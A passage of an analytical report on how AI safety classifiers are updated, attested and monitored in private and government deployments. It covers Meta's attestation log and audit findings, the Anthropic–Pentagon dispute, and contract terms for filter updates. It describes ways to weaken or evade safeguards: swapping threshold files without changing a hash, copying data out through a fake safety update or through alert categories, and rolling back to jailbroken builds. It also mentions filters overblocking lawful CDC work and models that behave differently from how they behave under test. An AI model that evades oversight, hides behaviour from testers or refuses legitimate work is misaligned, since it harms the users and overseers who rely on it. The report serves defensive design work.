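4. Each machine presents Cloudflare's signature with its attestation report. WhatsApp has Cloudflare's public key built in and refuses to connect if the signature is missing or invalid.
5. Meta releases the build to researchers. If it contains a security fix that a supplier wants to keep confidential for now, Meta may delay this, typically for up to 90 days.

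Meta logs the parts of the system separately, including the operating system, the application, the model, its prompts and the thresholds for "integrity checks". A developer could do the same with a safeguard build. An update that changed only a threshold would then add one new entry, so reviewers wouldn't have to examine the rest again.

The system can also include classifiers. Meta designed it so that the company can't even see how much traffic goes to a classifier, because that might reveal the verdict. A developer that wants to ban people who ask for help with weapons would need the machine to send out some information about those verdicts.

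### A logged build may be out of date

Cloudflare's signature shows that Meta submitted a particular build on a particular date. That remains true after someone finds a flaw in the build, just as the developer's signature on build 41 remains valid after a jailbreak.

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) found that WhatsApp didn't check the age of log entries. In Trail of Bits' scenario, Meta fixes a flaw that exposes users' data, but a malicious engineer later starts a machine with the old build and sends users to it. Trail of Bits recommended putting a minimum version number in each release of the app and, in the longer term, having Cloudflare re-sign every accepted build daily.

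Meta chose expiry dates based on how often each part changes. It replaces the operating system image weekly, and the app rejects any image that Cloudflare signed more than three weeks ago. Models can stay valid for months.

Meta also publishes a revocation list of withdrawn builds every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list expires after 24 hours. Every machine has to present a valid list, and the app refuses any build on it. A malicious engineer could keep presenting an older list, but only until its signature expired.

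These rules would give very different results for build 41:

| What the user's app requires | How long build 41 could accept new connections after its withdrawal |
|---|---|
| The build is in the log | No limit |
| The build meets a minimum version stored in the app | Until the user updates the app |
| Cloudflare signed the build in the last three weeks | Up to three weeks |
| The build isn't on a revocation list signed in the last 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |

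If the developer treated a classifier's weights as a model, expiry alone could leave build 41 usable for months. In an emergency, the developer would therefore rely mainly on the revocation list. The list also adds a new point of failure, because phones would refuse every machine if Cloudflare stopped signing lists for more than a day.

Expiry and revocation depend on the time, so Meta's machines get an authenticated timestamp at startup and count forward from it with a processor clock that the host can't influence. The app also sends its time, and the machine uses the later of the two.

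As with Cohere's service, checks on the user's side won't stop someone who wants the old filter, because they could use an altered app that ignores the revocation list. The developer would need to apply the same checks before releasing the model's key.

### What the reviewers found at Meta

Trail of Bits lists 28 findings from the review. By August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 of them and partly resolved four. Several would matter for filter updates:

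| Finding | Status in August 2025 | Possible effect on a safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp accepted builds from test logs that nobody monitored | Resolved | The developer could log a weak filter where auditors wouldn't look |
| A machine started even after its check of private files had failed | Resolved | An altered classifier could run anyway |
| The hash of a private folder didn't cover the file names | Unresolved | An insider could swap two settings |
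| Outsiders couldn't rebuild the system image from source code | Partly resolved | Reviewers would have to study the compiled software |
| The log depended on Cloudflare's honesty | Unresolved | Two auditors could receive different histories |

The file-name problem is easy to overlook. Meta hashed each file in a folder, put the results in alphabetical order by file name, and hashed them together:

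folder hash = H(H(first file) ‖ H(second file))

Suppose a folder contains two thresholds, 0.4 in a file named "threshold_live" and 0.9 in one named "threshold_test". An insider renames the first file "spare" and the second "threshold_live". The contents stay in the same order, so the folder's hash doesn't change. But the classifier now uses 0.9 as its live threshold and lets through many more dangerous requests.

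Hess and colleagues recommended hashing a package that includes the file names. Meta replied that private files can't contain unmeasured code and that its internal controls limit the risk. This reply addresses hidden software, but someone could weaken a safety classifier without adding any code.

The reviewers also found that a machine could run a genuine, logged build and still be the wrong machine for a request. Meta's system included a service called Output Guard, apparently a filter for the model's answers. A malicious insider could have redirected a request meant for Output Guard to a machine that summarized messages. Meta's first fix blocked the unmonitored logs but didn't let the software specify which type of machine to use. The October 2026 white paper describes a separate policy for each service, which should prevent this redirection.

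Cloudflare could also show one auditor one entry and later show another auditor a different entry with the same sequence number. To detect this, the auditors would have to compare every entry. Hess and colleagues suggested linking the entries:

D_new = H(D_old ‖ T_new)

Here D_old is the hash of the history so far, T_new is the new entry and H is a hash function. If two auditors have the same latest hash, they know their histories match. Meta planned to improve the log, but in October 2026 it still described it as a simple one maintained by a third party. Cheating would require Cloudflare and Meta to work together, so the log protects well against a single dishonest employee but less well against pressure on both companies.

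### A "safety" update that copies out data

A safety classifier is a convenient place to hide surveillance because it reads every request and answer and may legitimately send alerts. Customers also expect urgent updates to it, which they have little time to examine.

A government could secretly order the developer to send the ministry a build 43 that copies out documents, like the false security update that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe. A minimum-version rule would accept it. If the machines also required a log entry, the developer would have to publish the build's hash, and the ministry could then ask why it was receiving a build that nobody else had.

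Apple and Meta hide who is making each request, so an attacker who controls a few machines can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to them. Another company relays the request and removes the user's IP address, and an anonymous credential shows that the user is allowed to use the service. For some features, Meta skips the relay once its own gateway has selected a machine without knowing who the user is.

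The ministry can't be anonymous, because the machines are in its own data centre. It would have to compare its build with the builds other customers run, and treat any build made only for the ministry as suspicious. If it needed a customized filter, it would want its own reviewer to examine that build first.

Logging a bad build also doesn't stop it from running. With a 90-day delay before release, outsiders could discover the problem too late, because a spy who needs one week's documents might accept discovery three months later. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta set a maximum delay and have an outside reviewer examine any build it couldn't release on time.

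Someone also has to look at the records. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how auditors can check what ran on a particular day by comparing saved attestation reports with published code. Miller also describes a recent test in which security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them, including one that apparently runs only private inference in trusted execution environments. Customers may therefore want to test a service's behaviour as well as its attestation.

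### Hashes without weights

The log can hold a hash of the classifier instead of the classifier itself. Meta keeps its models and system prompts private and logs only their hashes. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), on a second review of the WhatsApp service, also notes that the log holds prompt hashes. Reviewers under contract can see the private files and check that they match the logged hashes.

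Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a classifier's weights from a hash. A threshold is different because there are so few possible values. If a file contains only a number from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, an attacker can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number r:

log entry = H(r ‖ threshold)

The developer gives r and the threshold to the reviewers, who can recompute the entry. Anyone else would have to guess r too.

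Publishing the weights would help attackers much more than publishing hashes. The attackers whom Cunningham and colleagues hired made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final design. An attacker with a private copy of a classifier could make that many in 33 minutes, at 100 prompts a second, without the developer noticing. The probe would be less useful to attackers without the guarded model, but they could still practise on the second-stage classifier.

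The enforcement code can reveal weaknesses too. Anyone who could read the code for Anthropic's older system would have learned that its answer filter didn't receive the questions. Attackers exploited this anyway, and Anthropic has since published the design. Keeping code secret may slow attackers, but it also prevents reviewers from finding faults like the ones at Meta.

The difference between two builds may be the most useful information for an attacker. If the developer publishes the code for both builds while the ministry is still running build 41, an attacker could compare them to see exactly what build 42 repairs. The developer could log build 42's hash immediately and release its code after the last site retires build 41. A fixed maximum delay would keep one slow site from holding back publication indefinitely.

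Attackers can tell from even a bare hash that something has changed, and they might start looking for sites that haven't updated. That seems a small risk to accept in exchange for evidence that every customer received the same filter. But nobody can tell from the hash what the filter detects. A developer could train a classifier to flag every mention of a particular politician and send the same weights to everyone. Reviewers would need to test the weights for this kind of misuse as well as for jailbreaks.

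### OpenAI's private safety checks

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system processes prompts and answers in "attested confidential environments" that hide the data from OpenAI. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) describes Private Inference as one of two parts of a package called Private Intelligence. The other part combines a promise not to keep customers' prompts and answers, called zero data retention, with a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing.

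OpenAI previewed the monitoring system in August. OpenAI's existing automated checks for these customers judge each exchange separately, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The new system looks for patterns across related exchanges, such as someone repeatedly testing the safeguards or an agent continuing after a user has told it to stop.

The records stay on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against an account. The customer can share more, for example when appealing a decision.

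OpenAI's August preview doesn't cover software updates or a public log of builds. The company promised a technical white paper for September, and Miller links to the published version. In the abstract for a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists software updates among the challenges of private safety systems. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this infrastructure.

Updating the detector can change what its alerts reveal. Suppose each alert gives one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels. It then has 64 possible values and can carry six bits. A malicious detector would need about 4,000 such alerts to copy out a 3,000-character document at eight bits per character, and the customer would probably notice that many. But a single alert could reveal that an employee had mentioned a secret project, if someone had trained the detector to look for the project's name.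 A public log would help customers confirm that they all had the same detector, but they would still need someone to test it.

### Anthropic runs the detector, and the customer keeps the records

Anthropic has taken a related approach with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which AWS announced for Fable 5.1 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can store activity records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of those records for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.

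Alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate them, so no Anthropic employee has to review the data. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, many of them in regulated industries with strict rules about who may read their records. According to *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic is releasing the system in phases and plans to make it broadly available in the fall.

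Because Anthropic operates the detection, it can presumably improve its detector without asking each customer to approve and install a new build. If it replaces the detector centrally, customers also have no old copy to restore. This avoids most of the delay in the ministry's invented timetable, but only for detecting misuse afterwards:

| Update problem | Anthropic's detector and the customer's stored records | A safety classifier on the ministry's machines |
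|---|---|---|
| Each site has to approve a new build | Probably not, if Anthropic updates it centrally | Yes, under an exact-hash policy |
| The site's operator can restore an old build | No, if Anthropic alone runs it | Yes, unless other checks prevent it |
| A new build can find earlier uses of a jailbreak | Yes, while the records remain | Only if the site keeps records and checks them again |
| It can block a dangerous answer | No | Yes |
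| It can work without an outside connection | Not if Anthropic runs it remotely | Yes |

Stored records let the developer find misuse that its detector missed at the time. If the developer learns about a jailbreak on Monday and improves the detector on Friday, it can run the new detector on the records to find people who used the jailbreak earlier in the week. A new real-time filter can block only requests that arrive after it is installed.

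But an alert on Friday comes too late to block weapon instructions that someone received on Monday. Anthropic says none of the options changes the model's behaviour, so the ministry would still need build 42 to close the jailbreak. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic is also giving eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so its detectors can't search weeks of those customers' past exchanges. This makes the real-time filters more important.

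Alerting the customer works well when a thief has stolen an employee's credentials, because the customer wants to stop the thief, but badly if the people who receive the alerts are involved in the misuse. OpenAI's arrangement gives the developer at least a category and severity to act on.

The customer also has to trust the software that reads its records. The customer's audit log might show which files Anthropic's detector opened, but not everything the detector did with them. Attestation and a public log could help, and the customer could cut off access by disabling its encryption key. For an air-gapped ministry, the detector would have to run on site, and the ministry would again have to approve each new version and retire the old one.

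## Claude and OpenAI models on US classified networks: who may change the filter

When a model runs on someone else's network, the developer usually needs permission to replace its filter. In 2026, a dispute over who controls a deployed model reached the US courts. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to supply models to the Department of War, the US government's current name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic told the courts it can't access or change Claude once the model is running on the department's systems. OpenAI says it runs and updates the safeguards around its own models there.

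Neither company's public account of its arrangement mentions remote attestation, so everything here about builds 41 and 42 is an inference.

### Anthropic can't change a deployed model

The department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. On March 20, 2026, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told a court that the company had never been able to make Claude stop working, alter its functions or shut off access. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), a repost of a WIRED article, quotes the statement. Newsday reported that Anthropic repeated this in a 96-page filing to an appeals court in April.

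The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest description. The judge accepted Ramasamy's technical account because the government offered no evidence against it. After handing the model to the department or a contractor, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts and can't access, alter or shut down the model. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

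Cloud providers and the department test each new model before it goes into use. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with answers from other models and from people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

The public version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If someone found a jailbreak for Claude Gov, there would apparently be no blocking classifier for Anthropic to repair. Fixing the jailbreak would require training a new model and putting it through another round of tests.

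Anthropic's usage policy for the department forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the California court, these bans are purely contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them.

### OpenAI runs its own safeguards

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only service, with no models on devices in the field. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the safeguards around the model), and its security-cleared staff stay involved. Its three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company says cloud deployment lets it check independently that nobody crosses these lines, including by "running and updating classifiers".

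OpenAI has published two passages from the contract. The first allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with the law, operational needs and established safety protocols. The second, which the parties added by March 2, prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through data the government buys. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

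Neither passage mentions classifiers. The statement about updating them comes from OpenAI's description of the service, so outsiders can't tell whether the department may refuse or postpone an update. OpenAI also doesn't say whether these classifiers block requests or only report them. If they only report, they couldn't stop a jailbreak even when up to date, or interrupt a military operation after a bad update.

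In April, Google made a third kind of deal, for Gemini in classified settings. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), relying on a report in The Information, says Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "shameful", according to Fortune (2026). A customer with this power can quickly remove a filter setting that blocks legitimate work, but it can also ask for a looser filter for worse reasons. Turner complained that the deal contained no legal restrictions.

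### The Pentagon's argument about a veto

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In early March, the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of sensitive defence contracts.

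Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the memo behind the decision. He argued that Anthropic was trying to give itself an "operational veto" by restricting lawful military operations. Part of this argument was about the contract. Michael later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line, which would have made a commander wait for the company to answer.

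The other, technical part was Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed a red line. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company wanted any such role. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's two exceptions concern broad areas of use.

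The department changed its technical argument within weeks. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still warned of interference during an operation, but the next declaration, on March 24, covered only the risk in model updates. The government later told the California court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the department feared Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into the next model before delivering it.

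Testing might not catch that, because a model could answer every test prompt normally and still behave differently on a rare request nobody thought to try. The concern is technically reasonable, but it applies to every supplier. The judge noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had offered no evidence that its existing tests were inadequate.

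The agreement with OpenAI also weakens the technical argument. Days before Michael wrote the memo, the department had accepted a service from OpenAI, which says it runs and updates the safeguards itself. That gives OpenAI much more control over a system in use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The department seems to have cared less about who could install an update than about whether it trusted the company and whether the company accepted its contract terms.

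### Two courts and two laws

The department had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each in a different court. On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The judge found no reason to believe that Anthropic would do so, and held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. The judge also noted that the department itself controls when a new Claude model goes into use.

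Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation on September 25. The vote was 2 to 1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the reasoning. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter.

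Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". On this view, refusing all updates would protect the department from Anthropic but leave it with an ageing model.

The ruling could affect filters too, although the judges weren't considering one. Under the majority's reading, a developer that sends the department a classifier blocking some category of military request might be manipulating the product to deny its function, even if the developer announced the change and had a good safety reason. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the law as covering only deceptive and intentionally subversive acts, which would exclude an openly documented filter update.

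On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

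### The case for letting the developer update

OpenAI doesn't explain in its account of the agreement why its classifiers need updating, but one reason is that filters go out of date quickly. If a developer can't install a new filter, it can't protect the network from new jailbreaks, however quickly it trains a better one.

Users of a classified network have security clearances, so the department has less to fear from curious strangers than from a disloyal employee, a spy with a stolen account, or a foreign service that hides instructions in a document for an AI agent to read. Such attackers can prepare a jailbreak carefully and use it only once. The developer is also less likely to notice the attack, because it may never see the prompts. It might learn of the technique only when someone tried it on the public service, and would then need a quick way to get the fix onto the classified network.

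A commander who uses Claude Gov doesn't have to worry that Anthropic will change the model during an operation. But if someone finds a jailbreak, the weakness stays until a new model has passed the department's tests. With OpenAI's service, a fix could arrive much sooner, but so could a faulty update that causes lawful requests to be refused.

Overblocking is a problem even when nobody intends it. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the California court, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing suggested that the CDC suspected malice. A public health agency has reason to ask about dangerous diseases, but a filter for the general public has to screen such questions. The CDC needed the developer's help to do its work, so a rule barring developers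 from changing anything would have hurt the customer in this case.

### Seven powers over one update

Both sides in the dispute talk about control as if one party either has it or doesn't. For a filter update, control consists of at least seven powers, which a contract can give to different parties:

| Power | Claude Gov | OpenAI's service for the department |
|---|---|---|
| Build the update | Anthropic | OpenAI |
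| Sign it as genuine | Not public | Not public |
| Test it on the customer's behalf | Cloud providers and the department | Not public |
| Approve it | The department | OpenAI claims full discretion; whether the department must also agree is not public |
| Install it | Apparently the department or a contractor | OpenAI, by its own account |
| Delay it | The department | Not public |
| Retire the old version | The department; Anthropic can't shut it down | Apparently OpenAI; whether the department can object is not public |

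For Claude Gov, the table covers whole models because the public record describes no separate blocking filter. The department holds nearly every power except the power to build models, which is the one that worried the majority in Washington. The department can refuse a new model, but no approval process lets it take that power from Anthropic or make Anthropic train the model it wants.

The department could get around this for a filter, though not for a model. It could have another company build a second classifier that reads the ordinary text of requests and answers, and run it alongside the developer's. Neither company could then weaken the protection alone, because a dangerous request would have to get past both. But the second company wouldn't have the developer's collection of working jailbreaks, and two filters would block more legitimate work than one. Adding a second filter also wouldn't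 stop the developer's filter from refusing too much.

The power to delay is easy to overlook because it may not appear in the contract. An official who has no right to reject build 42 can still schedule its installation for next month. If nobody limits such delays, the official can effectively block safety repairs. A developer who can install builds without consent has a similar power to block operations.

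Large organizations can take a long time to retire software. When the department excluded Anthropic in March, its chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove the company's products, even though the department had just called them a threat to national security. Replacing a filter should be much easier than replacing a supplier, but a rule that old filters must be removed within days would still need preparation well before the first emergency.

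### Governments that depend on foreign developers

The US government can pressure a US company. Before the designation, Hegseth threatened to get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. A foreign ministry can't do that, and it also has to consider possible vetoes from both the developer and the developer's government.

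In June, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone, which is the best evidence that the second veto is real. A ministry using a developer-run cloud service would have lost the model within hours. A ministry with a copy on the same terms as Claude Gov could have kept working, because Anthropic would have had no technical means of switching that copy off, but the jailbreak would have remained unfixed.

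Its repair might also have been delayed. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, so Anthropic's lawyers might have hesitated to send a foreign ministry anything that helped it keep a model running. A government could therefore cause a freeze attack unintentionally, just by making the developer unsure whether an update is legal.

A contract can't fully solve this. In March, Amodei offered to keep supplying models and engineers to the department during the move to another supplier, for as long as Anthropic was "permitted to do so". A developer could hardly promise a foreign ministry more than that. The ministry could ask the developer's government for advance permission to receive filter repairs even during a dispute. That government might well agree, since a broken filter on a powerful model abroad endangers it too.

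Governments may object to foreign updates for other reasons. A foreign power could order the developer to alter the software in an update. The developer can also threaten to withhold repairs during negotiations. And a filter enforces somebody's judgment about which uses are acceptable. Anthropic's red line on surveillance protects Americans, and OpenAI's contract protects "U.S. persons and nationals". A European ministry would presumably want a classifier that protects its own citizens, and wouldn't want an update to change whom it protects without warning.

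Google's plan for Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated is one way to divide these powers. Google would build the updates, and local partners could block them in extreme cases. This seems a sensible starting point because it lets most repairs through and still gives the customer some protection against a hostile update.

It matters a lot who decides what counts as extreme. A ministry would surely count an update that copied its documents out. It might also count a filter that blocked half its requests, which Google might see as an ordinary fault to fix in the next release. An outside arbitrator could settle such cases, but would have to decide within days.

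### A fixed testing period

The department and a developer could agree on how long the department may test each build, for example 14 days for a routine update and two days for an emergency one. The period should start when the testers receive a working copy. The contract also has to cover what happens if they don't finish in time. It would be better to send the decision to a named senior official, who must approve the build or give a written reason for refusing within a day, than to set a default. With automatic approval the department might install a filter that nobody has examined, and with automatic refusal an official could block a repair by doing nothing.

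Two days is enough to learn something useful about overblocking. Suppose the department takes n ordinary requests at random, all of which build 41 allows, and finds that build 42 allows them all too. If build 42 would newly block a share p of such requests, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^n

This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. With 3,000 requests, the department can be 95% confident that build 42 newly blocks less than about 0.1% of its ordinary work. At one request a second, the test takes 50 minutes. The department can run it on its own network, so the developer never sees the classified requests.

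A random sample is much less likely to catch sabotage, because someone who wanted to obstruct one kind of operation could make the filter block only requests about it. The department should add a separate set of requests that must not be refused, and keep them secret from the developer. It also has to test whether build 42 stops the jailbreak, and it needs at least some working examples from the developer to do that.

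### Emergency updates limited to the filter

The department could also allow a faster process for repairs that change only the classifier's weights and thresholds, not the model or the surrounding code. The developer could use it for agreed subjects, such as biological weapons, but couldn't add new ones. If the surrounding code accepts only "allow" or "block" from the classifier, an update can't rewrite the model's answers. These limits would largely address the concern about a secretly altered model.

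It doesn't remove the veto, though, because a classifier that blocks everything effectively shuts the system down. The department could guard against this by mixing its secret test requests into normal traffic after each update. If the new filter blocked more than an agreed share of them, the system would switch to a spare build approved in advance and alert both parties. The total number of blocked requests should not trigger the switch, because an attacker could then send a flood of dangerous requests to make the new filter look overactive and force the system off it.

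Repairs that also change the surrounding code would still need full testing. Anthropic couldn't use the faster process until Claude Gov had a blocking classifier. The department might resist adding one, but it has accepted OpenAI's classifiers, so its objection is presumably to a filter it can't test or control.

### A latest date for installation

A deadline limits how long either side can leave a known jailbreak open. For an emergency, the date would have to be much earlier than under Google's 30-day rule for customers who run its air-gapped platform. With two days for testing, three for rollout and retirement of the old build on the same day, the ministry in the invented timetable would finish on day 13:

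| Event | Original timetable | Emergency terms |
|---|---|---|
| Developer signs build 42 | Day 8 | Day 8 |
| Ministry approves it | Day 22 | Day 10 |
| All machines run it | Day 25 | Day 13 |
| Ministry retires build 41 | Day 30 | Day 13 |

The hard part is deciding what happens if the ministry misses the deadline. If the model stops running when the lease ends, the deadline will be enforced, but the developer will effectively have an off switch. The Pentagon objected to that power, even though Anthropic turned out not to have it. A military fighting a war is very unlikely to agree to it.

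A limited waiver might be acceptable to both sides. A named official could keep build 41 running for up to 14 more days by taking responsibility in writing and restricting access to the staff who most need it. In the example, build 41 could then run until day 27, three days less than under the original timetable. If the official ignored that limit too, the developer could end the contract, as OpenAI says it could if the government violated its terms. Ending the contract wouldn't switch off a copy like Claude Gov, but the department would get no more models from that supplier. For a civilian ministry whose model could help someone build a weapon, an automatic stop seems more reasonable, provided the ministry has a weaker model to fall back on.

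These terms would achieve little if the government could order a looser threshold the day after installation, as Google's agreement might allow. The contract should treat such an order as a new build. The department would have to put the request in writing, the developer would test the looser setting against known jailbreaks, and the change would apply only to the users who needed it.
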